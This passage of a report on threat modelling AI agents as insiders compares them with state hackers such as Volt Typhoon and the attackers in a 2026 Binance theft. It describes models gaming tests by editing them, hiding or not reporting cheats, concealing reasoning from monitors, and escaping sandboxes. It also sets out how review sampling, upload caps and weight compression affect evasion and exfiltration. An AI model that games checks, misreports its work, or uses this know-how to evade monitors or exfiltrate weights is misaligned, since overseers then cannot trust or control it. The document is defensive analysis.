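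A defense that slows an attacker down gives the defender more time to detect the attack only if the defender can observe the extra work. A state actor can spend six months developing an exploit on its own computers, and the target will notice nothing until the exploit is used. A misaligned agent that has no other computers must do this work on the company's machines. If an agent assigned to fix a web page spends $1,000 of computing on studying the operating system, the company should be able to notice, as long as it records what each agent spends and compares that with the agent's task. The same defense may therefore help catch an agent but do little to catch a state actor, at least before the state actor gets in.

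Friction can also work without detection if what the attacker wants soon becomes worthless. If a stolen login expires after one hour and an attacker needs three hours to make use of it, the delay is enough. The defense fails if the attacker becomes able to use a login within an hour or can keep stealing new ones.

Defenses that slow attackers down with little burden on the organization are also worth keeping for their effect on less persistent attackers. If they drive away most opportunists, security staff have fewer alarms to investigate and more time for the attacker who remains. More burdensome defenses are harder to justify, especially when they delay employees every day but delay an AI agent by only a few seconds.

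Any estimate of how much time friction adds will soon be out of date. The change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra cut the median attack time on Zero Energy from 42.6 hours to 15.4, which would more than cancel the effect of a defense that doubled attack time. A company that relies on a delay should therefore measure it again with each new generation of models and compare it with the time its staff took to respond in their latest exercise.

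## Judging defenses that assume the attacker is outside

A firewall or a login page can take an outsider months of work to get past, but an insider never has to get past it. Alarms tuned to unfamiliar users and secrecy about a company's systems are weak against insiders for much the same reason.

### Perimeters and login checks

To get through a company's network perimeter, an outsider must find a flaw in a firewall or similar device, or use an entrance meant for staff, such as a *virtual private network* (VPN), an encrypted connection for remote workers. Finding an unpublished flaw may take an expert weeks, whereas exploiting a published flaw in an unpatched firewall may take almost no effort, because someone has already posted working code.

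The attacker also pays this cost only once. If getting in costs $1 million and the attacker stays for five years, the perimeter adds about $550 a day to the cost of the operation. For a coding agent, getting in costs nothing, because the company starts it on a machine behind the firewall.

To get past a login check, an outsider must guess or steal a password and often a second proof of identity, such as a code from an employee's phone. A company gives an agent a login along with its work, and if the agent is to run overnight, that login has to work without anyone approving a prompt on a phone. A second proof of identity therefore helps against a thief who has an employee's password, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing its own account, because a login check establishes only whose account is in use and not what the user intends to do with it.

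### How Volt Typhoon became an insider

A state actor starts outside these defenses, so they apply to it at first. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state, is a well-documented example of one that got inside. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published in February 2024 with the NSA, the FBI and several allied agencies, describes the group's intrusions at American communications, energy, transport and water organizations.

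The group usually got in by exploiting flaws in the internet-facing equipment that forms the perimeter, such as firewalls and VPN devices. In one case, it probably got in through an unpatched firewall. The group then connected through the VPN, as a remote employee would, and used valid accounts to move between machines. It rarely installed malware, preferring tools already on the machines. It kept its access to some networks for at least five years.

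Changing passwords would not necessarily have removed the group. It repeatedly copied its victims' databases of account names and scrambled passwords to keep its logins current. It probably did this at one organization on three central servers over four years.

Otherwise the intruders did little once inside. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt essential services during a future crisis or conflict, which would explain why it returned to the same organizations for years without stealing much. An attacker with this aim doesn't weigh what it could steal against the effort of the attack, and it can't substitute an easier victim for a particular water system.

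Five years may not be typical. Some victims were small organizations with limited security, and a better-defended company might have found the intruders sooner. But the agencies could describe only the intrusions that somebody had discovered, so longer ones may be missing.

A patched firewall and a strong login check deserve full credit in a threat model where a state actor has not yet broken in, but once the actor is inside, they deserve as little credit as they do against an AI agent.

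### Kerckhoffs's principle

Many companies keep quiet about the layout of their networks, the names of their systems and the security products they use. This makes more work for an outsider. Before breaking in, Volt Typhoon extensively studied its targets' network layout, security measures, key technical staff and normal patterns of work.

Cryptographers have known since the nineteenth century that it is risky to depend on such secrecy. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not need to be secret and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Armies lose equipment and soldiers get captured, so an enemy will eventually learn how a cipher works. An army can replace a short key quickly, but replacing the cipher and teaching everyone the new one takes far longer.

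This rule is a specific case of Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about its design except the key. Saltzer and Schroeder included the principle among their design principles as "open design". A company can follow it and still keep its network diagrams private, but it should judge its security as if it had published them.

A coding agent may need to read the code that enforces the company's access rules, the instructions for responding to an alarm, and messages from engineers complaining that one of the checks is unreliable. A new employee might take months to absorb all this, but an agent can search it in minutes. Pistillo and colleagues point out that under US guidance on insiders, a "special understanding" of an organization already counts as a form of access, and that models may increasingly have this understanding of national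 security systems.

A company can apply the principle by listing its secrets and asking whether the agent can read each one and how quickly the company could change it. The name of an internal server is a poor defense because renaming the server might take weeks, and the agent could look up the new name the same day. A password that an engineer left in a script is easy to change, but somebody first has to realize that the agent has seen it. Once the company has replaced that password and stored the new one where the agent can't read it, it can count the new password as a defense.

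Alarm settings are a harder case. An agent that knows an alarm goes off at 100 downloads can stop at 99, so the company has good reason to hide the number. Hiding it is concealment, but the number is more like a key than a network diagram is, because the company can change it every week and store it where the agent cannot read it. The company still shouldn't rely on secrecy alone, since an agent might discover the limit by exceeding it and seeing whether anyone reacts.

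### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denied involvement.

The attack took five months, according to Binance's investigation as reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In June, an engineer on the team that develops the exchange's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were, and they could still use that knowledge.

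In September, someone posing as a project director at a nonexistent company contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several rounds of interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. Greig (2026) adds in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that Binance's security software missed the malware and that the attackers removed traces of how they had got in. On October 20, they used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' computers.

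Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorizes transfers from Binance's wallets. They apparently didn't need to copy the wallets' secret keys, because they could get the service to use the keys for them. A secret key offers little protection against somebody who can send commands to the system that holds it, though Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the key keeps the enemy out.

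Binance noticed the first large transfers, which came to almost $400 million, but had no response prepared. Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin then left the exchange, followed by dozens of further transactions. The company said it had lost valuable time because it had to work out during the attack how to revoke access.

TraderTraitor does not focus on a single target. The FBI also blames it for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April 2026. Binance could in principle have driven the group to an easier victim, but this would have been difficult because attempts on Binance brought in so much money on average. Binance said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts during 2026. If these and the successful campaign count as 58 attempts, and about $3.5 billion of the stolen money escaped an early freeze, each attempt brought in an average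 of $60 million.

This is a rough calculation made with hindsight, and the group probably kept much less. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, said the group quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage. But even if it kept only a tenth, the average attempt was worth $6 million, and a company is unlikely to make a fake job interview cost the attacker that much.

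### When an outsider takes over an insider

Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, considers the hijacked AI tool the only new element in the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says none of the other steps required an AI model. Attackers have used fake recruiters, malicious files and stolen credentials for years. Binance described the software only as an internal AI tool, so it may not have been an agent that could take long series of actions on its own.

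Even so, the theft connects two threat models that a company might otherwise keep separate, one for misaligned AI and one for state actors. An outsider gained the use of software that Binance had already let in. Anyone who can give an agent instructions may be able to use its access, so the list of what the agent can reach also belongs in the threat model for state actors. This applies even if the company fully trusts the model, because a perfectly obedient agent may obey a thief using an engineer's computer.

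If an AI tool has enough access to help a thief take over two developers' computers, a misaligned model with the same access might be able to take them over on its own. Limiting that access would help against both.

### The traces a state actor leaves

A state actor that is already inside resembles a misaligned model in many ways, but it usually had to break in, and it usually still has to receive instructions and take something out. Each of these steps can leave evidence.

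| Possible evidence | Volt Typhoon | Binance theft | Misaligned model that a company has deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Attacks on internet-facing devices, in one case visible in a firewall's crash logs | Malware on engineers' computers | None, because the company installed the model |
| Outside communication | Remote connections through the VPN | Remote control of engineers' computers | None needed |
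| Theft | Mostly login data | $6.3 billion in traceable cryptocurrency | None needed for sabotage |
| Concealment | Deleted logs | Tools that destroyed themselves | Perhaps none, if the harmful work looks ordinary |

State actors work hard to reduce this evidence but seldom remove all of it. The Binance attackers destroyed their tools and moved the money through thousands of wallets, but investigators could follow much of it. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that US authorities obtained court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion, part of about $2.7 billion that cryptocurrency platforms had frozen.

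Gekker and colleagues note that an agent inside a private network might choose its own course of action without outside contact, while ordinary malware would have to contact its operator for instructions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls a misaligned model an "agentic insider threat" and observes that common attack classifications misplace it because there is no outside adversary. The survey adds that no test before deployment can detect such a model. This is true only because the survey defines the threat as a model that behaves well in every test, which a real misaligned model might not do consistently.

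How well these defenses work depends on what the model is trying to do. A model copying its own weights to another computer would have to send out a great deal of data, which the company could look for. But a model that weakened a security check while repairing a program would submit the change in the usual way, from its usual account. The agents in the 2026 incidents left plenty of evidence, including messages and downloads, but they were trying to get something from outside. A company that watches only for break-ins and large transfers would have caught some of their activity but would probably miss the weakened check.

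### Why an agent's normal behavior is hard to define

If there is no break-in to find, the company may hope to notice the agent behaving strangely. Alarms for strange behavior compare a user's activity with a *baseline*, a record of what is normal for that user. An outsider with a stolen login has to imitate the account's owner, which takes some study but can be fairly easy. According to CISA, Volt Typhoon may in some cases have avoided using stolen logins outside working hours to keep from setting off such alarms.

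When a defense compares an agent with its own past behavior, the agent doesn't have to imitate anyone else to avoid detection. If the model has been misaligned from its first day, the company has recorded some of the misbehavior as normal. Comparing the agent with other agents may not help either, since they are often copies of the same model.

Baselines of normal behavior are hard to maintain even when the insiders are people. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) explains that analysts who know the organization must keep adjusting the baseline as each person's habits change, and that a baseline tuned to one company's staff rarely works at another. To distinguish an attack from unusual but legitimate work, an analyst must also know the person's role, current task and data. Existing systems produce far more false alarms than analysts can review.

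These problems are likely to be worse for agents whose tasks vary widely. Suppose half of an agent's tasks require reading 20 files and the other half require 2,000. The average is 1,010 files, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the numbers vary, is 990. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average goes off at 3,980 files. On a 20-file task, the agent could read almost 200 times as many files as it needs without setting off the alarm.

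A lower limit would catch more misuse but also interrupt more honest work. If a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks a day and the alarm wrongly flags 1 percent of them, staff will have to check 1,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, this would take 21 people a full working day.

The company could instead set a baseline for each task. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a method for observing agents, gives some reason to think this is possible. Its tests used two fast open-weight models and 77 tasks from a collection covering eight fields, including software engineering and mathematics. In these tests, runs of different tasks could be distinguished from repeated runs of the same task by comparing the resources the agents used.

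Comparing an agent's run with earlier runs of the same task suits repetitive work, such as processing invoices, better than open-ended work. An agent that investigates why a program has slowed down may never receive the same task again, so there are no earlier runs to compare. Telling an honest run from one with a single harmful step is also harder than telling two different tasks apart.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, reports that the experts interviewed considered looking for abnormal behavior the most practical method. It can reveal threats that nobody has seen before, but one expert warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal activity. The interviews also suggested that, in cybersecurity generally, human-written descriptions of known threats have worked better than automatic alarms for anything unusual.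 Until recently, there were few known cases of agent misbehavior to base such descriptions on. The incidents of 2026 provide some, such as agents leaving messages for each other in a service meant for software packages.

### What these defenses still do

Firewalls are still worth keeping. Binance's defenses stopped 57 attempts in ten months, and although the company hasn't said how many of these the perimeter or login checks caught, it would have been much worse off without them. Keeping outsiders out also leaves fewer people who could take over a company's agents, so cutting the perimeter budget to pay for controls on agents could increase the danger from those agents.

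Some measures aimed at outsiders also help after an attacker gets in. CISA told organizations to patch internet-facing systems, adopt login checks that resist phishing, replace equipment its maker no longer supports, and store their logs in a central system. The first three mainly keep attackers out. Central logs also help against an insider, because deleting the records on one machine leaves the central copy intact, provided that neither the intruder nor an AI agent can alter the central system.

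Giving each agent its own login can also help defend against the agent that holds it. The company can then tell which agent did what and cut off one account without stopping the others. If agents share an engineer's login, the records may not show whether the engineer or an agent made a change.

Segal's advice is meant to stop an outsider from becoming an insider. He recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine. This would have made the fake coding test far less useful to the Binance attackers, and it doesn't depend on an engineer recognizing a false recruiter. Segal's claim that it "removes the entire attack" is somewhat too strong, since OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox.

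Segal also points out that an employee who becomes suspicious after such an interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job on a company laptop. He had no evidence that this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. The promise is easy to make, and an earlier report could give the company weeks to remove an intruder who has just got in.

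## Judging defenses that rely on punishment, loyalty and human review

Employers guarded against their own staff long before AI models existed, and many of their methods have little to do with computers. They check applicants' backgrounds, ask new staff to sign contracts, encourage people to report odd behavior and threaten thieves with dismissal or prison. A company with a coding agent has probably already paid for these measures, so it needs to know how much protection each one gives when the insider is a model.

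*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), the journal version of *I'm Sorry Dave*, sorts personnel security methods into those used before an organization trusts someone and those used after. Martin and Mercer think some of these methods can carry over to AI by analogy, but admit that the evidence behind them is weak even for people.

Pistillo and colleagues found that most US government rules on insiders define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so an agency's insider program may not cover the AI models on its networks. They propose testing each model under the conditions in which it will be used, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would still prevent harm if it got past both.

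### Vetting before hire

Investigators vet applicants by looking for reasons to distrust them, such as a criminal record, large debts or ties to a foreign service. Steve Kelly, a retired FBI agent, says in *Control & Computer Security*, a conversation with Buck Shlegeris, that about four million people hold US security clearances. Investigators sometimes check an applicant's history back to their eighteenth birthday and interview neighbors in person.

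It is hard to tell how well vetting works. According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders turned against their employer after joining, so a perfect check on the first day would have missed them. But vetting may be why so few people join with hostile plans, because the applicants it turned away never became insiders.

An AI model can't be vetted by interviewing its neighbors, as a person can. Martin and Mercer suggest treating the developer's published description of a model as its CV, and having a body such as AISI keep something like a criminal record for AI systems. METR's list of agent incidents already provides part of such a record.

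A model is much easier to vet with sting operations than a person is. Kelly said it would be highly unusual to run a sting on a randomly chosen employee, because investigators first need grounds for suspicion and must avoid entrapment. Stings on employees are also expensive. With a model, entrapment is not a concern, and the cost is spread over all the work its copies will do. Shlegeris compared a model to an employee who lives for a million years, which would justify spending 1,000 person-years on stings.

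Asking a model how it would behave is much less useful than observing what it does. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 200 work dilemmas that each offered an honest option and a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut. They then gave it small programming tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts, each time by changing its program to satisfy the faulty test.

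Even a test of behavior may not predict what a model does elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120 attempts at Ozer and Nti's tasks. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested the same model on a different set of programming tasks, which were impossible to pass honestly, and it cheated on 39 of 90. The tasks and instructions differed, so both results may be right, but a company that had run only the first test would have seen no cheating. This supports Pistillo and colleagues' proposal to test a model in the setting where it will be used. They also want agencies to keep checking a model's reliability after deployment, which makes sense because an earlier version's results may not apply to a new one.

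### Contracts and loyalty

A contract sets out what employees may not do and gives the employer legal grounds to act if they do it. A model cannot sign a contract or pay damages. Martin and Mercer note that nobody has settled whether an AI system can be meaningfully accountable, or who should be accountable instead.

The remaining defense, a written rule, can be surprisingly effective. Ozer and Nti added an instruction that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it, and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. With this instruction, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Without it, under the same conditions, the five models that had cheated did so 88 percent of the time. The instruction probably helped partly because it gave the models an honest way to finish.

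Rules like this can prevent only the conflicts that somebody has thought of. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often recognized that the attack was out of scope and went ahead anyway. All a hostile model would learn from a clearer rule is what the company is worried about. Clear rules are therefore a low-effort defense against overreach, but the company should not rely on them when its threat model assumes concealed hostility.

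Loyalty is supposed to work in situations that no written rule covers. Martin and Mercer suggest that telling some models, in effect, that they are happy employees who are loyal to their employer might make them more trustworthy, but they cite no test of this idea. A company also cannot judge a model's loyalty by what the model writes. When Ozer and Nti asked GPT-5.6 Sol to imagine having human impulses, it gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals to take a shortcut and never cited fear of the consequences.

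### Observation by colleagues

Colleagues may notice that someone is drinking, has money trouble or has started to hate the company. Martin and Mercer recommend giving them a confidential way to report such concerns. Kelly said organizations with sensitive work should assume vetting has failed and appoint a separate team to look for the insider. US agencies adopted such programs more uniformly after Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, leaked classified files.

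Observation has often failed to expose human insiders. Pistillo and colleagues note that some hid what they were doing for decades. Observation is likely to be even weaker with a model, which has no private life to observe. The agents that work most closely with a model are often copies of it, and none of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to alert a human.

A company can at least ask the agent what it has done. In Ghosh's main study, Claude models cheated 55 times and admitted it every time when Ghosh asked them for a final report on their work. Without that request, two of the models had mentioned none of their 52 cheats.

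Other models disclosed less. Five models in Ozer and Nti's study cheated 467 times and clearly explained the problem in 30 percent of their reports. Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained it in 120 attempts. Asking takes little effort, so a company should do it, but it shouldn't treat a report that mentions no misconduct as evidence that there was none.

### Dismissal and prosecution

Punishment protects an employer in two ways. Fear of it may stop an employee from stealing, and a thief who has lost the job or gone to prison can no longer steal from the company. The second effect does not depend on fear, so it also works against a model.

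Pistillo and colleagues propose that an agency decide in advance which behavior disqualifies a model from access. If a model behaved that way, the agency would promptly contain it, revoke its permissions and hold a formal review. These measures belong under detection and response rather than sanctions.

Dismissing a model can be much more disruptive than dismissing a person. Shlegeris recalled that the FBI moved Robert Hanssen, an agent who was spying for Moscow, to a job without sensitive access before arresting him, and the rest of the FBI could carry on. When a company catches one copy of a model misbehaving, it has reason to suspect every copy, and Shlegeris pointed out that it is hard to fire everybody at once. If that model writes most of the company's code, managers will be tempted to explain the incident away. A revocation rule is more credible if the company has worked out how it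 would operate without the model.

### Can a model be deterred?

A model has no career or liberty to lose, but it doesn't follow that nothing can deter it. A model with a goal it hopes to pursue later has a reason to avoid retraining or shutdown. If it weighs consequences, it should make a harmful attempt only when

s × G > q × L

where s is the chance that the attempt succeeds, G is how much the model values success, q is the chance that the company catches it and L is what it would then lose.

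Detection could deter a model even when friction cannot. Suppose success is worth 100 units to the model, an attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, and the model would lose 50 units if caught and retrained. The expected gain from an attempt is 10 units, so a chance of capture above 20 percent should deter the model.

A model could lose more than a spy if caught, since retraining may change every future copy. But a model that cares only about finishing its current task loses nothing if the company shuts it down afterwards, and one that expects its developer to replace it within months also has little to lose.

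Detection also gives the model a reason to hide. If the company has a 30 percent chance of catching the attempt, the expected loss is 15 units, which should deter the model. If the model finds a way to cut that chance to 5 percent, the expected loss falls to 2.5 units and the attempt is worthwhile again.

Two studies tested whether telling models about monitoring makes them cheat less. Each figure in the table is the number of attempts, out of 60, in which the model cheated on an impossible programming task.

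| Study and model | Added to the instructions | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | An AI will review the full record of the session | 22 | 8 |
| Ghosh, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | A person will review the work | 22 | 6 |
| Ghosh, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The session is recorded | 22 | 6 |
| Ghosh, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | A rule against this kind of cheating, with no mention of monitoring | 22 | 1 |
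| Ozer and Nti, Kimi K3 | A human auditor will review every file change | 57 | 26 |
| Ozer and Nti, GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 58 | 45 |
| Ozer and Nti, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Same | 40 | 38 |
| Ozer and Nti, Qwen3.7-Plus | Same | 41 | 42 |
| Ozer and Nti, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Same | 60 | 60 |

Some models cheated less when they read that someone would check. Deterrence could explain this, but the notices may simply have reminded Sonnet that cheating was wrong, since the rule that mentioned no observer reduced cheating the most. Ghosh acknowledges that the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In Ozer and Nti's planned analysis, the auditor notice had no statistically significant effect. The differences between models come from later, exploratory analysis.

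The results for DeepSeek and Qwen are a reason not to rely on such notices. The auditor notice raised the share of cheating attempts in which the model considered detection from 18 to 53 percent for DeepSeek and from 17 to 62 percent for Qwen, but neither model cheated appreciably less. One Qwen agent edited the test file against its instructions, reasoning that a human auditor would understand.

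Ozer and Nti also cite research on human offenders that found the certainty of capture deters more than the severity of punishment. Neither study tested this on models, because neither announced a penalty for cheating. Ozer and Nti did threaten some agents with shutdown, but to pressure them to succeed. If the agents had feared shutdown, they might have cheated more to avoid it. But the three models that cheated in the original experiment did so in 67 percent of attempts with the threat and 68 percent without any pressure. They may not have cared about shutdown, or, as Ozer and Nti suggest, they may have taken the threat as a sign that they were being tested.

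Evidence of concealment is mixed. Ghosh gave Sonnet a second tool and falsely described it as private and unrecorded. If the recording notice had only led Sonnet to hide its cheating, Sonnet should have cheated with the private tool. It cheated in 4 of 60 attempts when that tool was available, compared with 6 with the notice alone and 24 with neither. It wrote none of the four cheats with the private tool. The experiment was large enough to rule out a full return to the rate without the notice, but it would probably have missed a rise halfway back to that rate.

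In another comparison, the share of cheats that Ghosh classed as stealthy rose from 15 of 41 to 8 of 9 when the models knew an AI would review their work. Ghosh advises care with this result, since knowing about the review may have prevented the obvious cheats without making the others any stealthier.

Retraining can also lead a model to conceal misconduct even if it doesn't anticipate punishment. If a developer penalizes only the misconduct it catches, training may favor misconduct that goes undetected. Ghosh cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models trained too hard against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

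To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the announced chance of detection and count all misconduct with a separate record that the model does not know about. They would expect different results:

| Explanation | When the announced chance of detection rises | When the model believes nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|
| The model fears the consequences | Total misconduct falls | Misconduct returns |
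| The notice reminds it of a rule | Total misconduct changes little once the rule is clear | Misconduct stays low |
| The model hides its misconduct | The announced monitor catches less, but the total does not fall | Misconduct continues, more openly |

Repeating the experiment with different penalties would show whether severity matters. It is hard to test how a model behaves when it believes it is unobserved, because a suspicious model may never believe that. It would then behave well throughout the experiment, much like a model that respects the rule.

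The claim that a model cannot be deterred is therefore too strong, but nobody has shown that fear of the consequences restrains one. A company should tell its agents that it monitors them, because this is easy and sometimes helps. When it assesses its defenses, though, it should assume that the notice will not stop a hostile model. It should still count the attempts that the monitoring itself stops, because the monitoring would stop them even if the model had no fear.

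### Deterring the government behind a state actor

A state actor's officers can often work from their own country, beyond the reach of foreign police, so the threat of arrest may not deter them. But their government has trade, diplomatic relations and secrets to protect, and it can order them to stop. A misaligned model may have nobody above it who could do that.

The 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues ranks a national AI deterrence strategy first in importance, based on scores from 14 workshop participants from industry, government and civil society. The strategy is not on the agenda's list of the ten most cost-effective priorities, probably because it would require several government departments to agree.

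The agenda proposes that the US government commit to responding, for example with economic sanctions, if another state steals a model's weights or sabotages AI infrastructure. Officials would follow a detailed, largely classified plan, and the government would publish a shorter statement to warn other states. Private companies own most of these systems and the US has not said how it would respond to an attack on them, so a foreign government may reasonably consider the risk of attacking acceptable.

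Attribution is one difficulty. According to Gekker and colleagues, the US usually works out who carried out a major cyberattack but has more trouble proving it in public. A public warning also reveals to other governments which assets are most valuable. The agenda aims only to make attacks less frequent and less severe by changing what a government spends or risks to carry them out.

Governments also differ in how much they have to lose. More sanctions would probably do little to deter North Korea, which already faces many. The FBI blames it for the $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026. In the case of Volt Typhoon, China may be easier to deter from disrupting a water system than from keeping quiet access to it, because disruption would be much more likely to provoke a response.

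A company cannot impose sanctions, so it should not count national deterrence among its own defenses. It can support that deterrence by keeping records that let investigators identify the attacker. Martin and Mercer also suggest persuading outsiders that any attempt to recruit or manipulate an organization's AI will fail and become public. That might deter a government from hijacking an agent, but it would have no effect on a model that acts on its own.

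### Second-person approval

Requiring a second person to approve a change works against human insiders because the second person is probably honest, and because an employee who wants to cause harm has to expose the plan to someone else. It also requires few enough changes that reviewers can read them properly.

Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 changes a day and each change takes ten minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 333 hours, a full day's work for 42 people. With ten reviewers, the company could review 480 of the changes carefully or spend 2.4 minutes on each of the 2,000.

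If those ten people choose changes at random and catch 90 percent of the harmful ones they read carefully, they will catch about 22 percent of all harmful changes. An attack that needs one harmful change will go unnoticed 78 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for an attack that needs ten separate changes. Reviewing a random sample is therefore much better at exposing a long campaign than at stopping a single act of sabotage. Spending 2.4 minutes on every change would be better only if reviewers still caught more than 22 percent of the harmful ones.

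Even a full team may start approving changes out of habit. If one change in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 48 a day will see a harmful one about every 208 working days. After ten months of harmless changes, the reviewer is likely to expect the next one to be harmless too. The reviewer may also rely on the agent's own explanation of the change, especially if the agent is usually right.

People also approve things because they want to help. Shlegeris said that Edward Snowden, who leaked secrets from the US National Security Agency, got passwords from colleagues by telling them he needed the access for his job. Kelly would not discuss the details, but said that a shared password would no longer be enough because systems now require a second proof of identity. Martin and Mercer warn that an AI might similarly persuade a manager to expand its access by claiming that it needs more to finish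 its work.

A company can test whether its reviewers are still paying attention by planting harmful changes for them to catch. Kelly described how the US agency responsible for airport security occasionally sends test items through its own checkpoints. If a company gave each reviewer one planted change a week, the reviewer would see about 42 planted changes for every real harmful one, and the company would learn how many planted changes get through. It would have to make sure that none could go live by accident.

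Automated review can remove most of the human labor. In Ghosh's study, an AI judge caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. At that rate, it would flag about 50 of 2,000 honest changes, which one person could check in a little over eight hours.

The result may not apply to a hostile model, because the cheating was obvious and the models admitted to it when asked. The judge was also one of the models being tested. If a model and its reviewer shared a hostile aim, the reviewer could approve everything the model did. Martin and Mercer recommend that models from different vendors check each other. This should make a shared aim less likely, although different models can still miss the same things.

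A company can reserve careful human review for the changes that could do the most damage. If 40 of the 2,000 daily changes affect the systems that monitor the agents, one person can read all 40 in less than seven hours. This works only if the agents do not decide which changes belong in that group.

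## Choosing what to put in place of the lost defenses

A company that no longer relies on bot checks, unpublished server names or the threat of prosecution to protect it from its agents can sensibly start by removing access that the task does not need. It can then put barriers where harm would be irreversible, revoke an attacker's access after failed attempts, and limit the damage from attacks that still succeed. This order puts first the steps that depend least on someone noticing an attack in time.

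Rescorla (2026) similarly writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that nobody knows how to secure agents completely, so current best practice is for operators to assume that agents will misbehave and to limit the harm they can do.

### Remove access the task does not need

Many agents work with an engineer's login, which gives access to everything the engineer might need in a year. A company can instead give the agent a separate credential for each task. When someone assigns the task, a service the agent does not control issues a credential listing the files and tools the task needs. Every system the agent contacts checks the credential, which expires after a set time.

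Suppose an AI agent uses an engineer's login, which opens 400 code repositories around the clock. Over 90 days, that is 864,000 repository-hours of access. If the agent does 20 tasks a day, and each needs three repositories for two hours, credentials limited to each task reduce the total to 10,800, one-eightieth as much. During any one task, a misaligned model or a state actor who takes over the agent can reach only three repositories, for at most two hours.

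A patient attacker can still wait, because the agent in this example does 1,800 tasks in 90 days and may work in all 400 repositories in that time. Expiring credentials limit what an attacker can reach at one time, but they limit the total it can collect only if the agent cannot save what it reads. The company should also remove tools that a whole class of tasks never needs. For instance, an agent that repairs payroll software may not need internet access.

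Gekker and colleagues add that task credentials make records more useful because they tie each action to a known task. They also warn that approvers' attention will be the scarce resource, and that staff will find ways around a permission system that uses too much of it.

### Put barriers where harm would be irreversible

A company can decide where it needs a barrier by comparing how long the harm takes with how long its staff take to respond. An attacker can steal a small file of secret keys in under a second, so even a team that answers every alarm within 30 minutes will be too late. The company can't recall the stolen file, whereas it can restore a damaged web page the next day.

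The weights of a large AI model are an unusual secret because the file is so big. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Greenblatt suggested that a company could use this to prevent theft by limiting the total amount of data leaving its servers. The limit might be strict enough that even an attacker with full control of the servers could not get the weights out, while customers still received their answers.

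A model file of 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, could leave over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. A cap of 1 gigabyte a day on outgoing data would stretch that to 1,000 days, so staff would have almost three years to notice a theft that might otherwise be over before anyone looked. Even if they never noticed, the model would be very old by the time the thief had all of it.

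The cap works only if it covers every route out. If the company applies it to each of 100 servers separately, the file can leave in ten days. A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. A state service may have recruited an employee who can do that, whereas a model would have to persuade someone.

The calculation also assumes that the thief cannot shrink the file much. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief can accept far more compression than a company running the model could, because the thief can spend time and computing power repairing the model afterwards. They compressed a small model 16-fold with little loss of ability. They estimate that 100-fold compression may be possible, but this estimate is based partly on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals,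 not on tests of a repaired large model.

Someone also has to monitor for theft. If the defender has a fixed chance q of detecting the theft each day, a thief who needs T days finishes undetected with probability (1 − q)ᵀ. The table applies this formula to the 1-terabyte file behind the 1-gigabyte cap.

| Compression | Days needed | Thief succeeds if q is 0.1% | If q is 1% | If q is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
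| None | 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | Almost never |
| 16-fold | 62.5 | 94% | 53% | 4% |
| 100-fold | 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |

With 100-fold compression, a company that has a 1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day will usually lose the model. Lowering the cap from 1 gigabyte to 10 megabytes a day would restore the original 1,000 days, but the company could then serve fewer customers. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, 1 gigabyte would serve about 33,000 users, and 10 megabytes would serve about 330.

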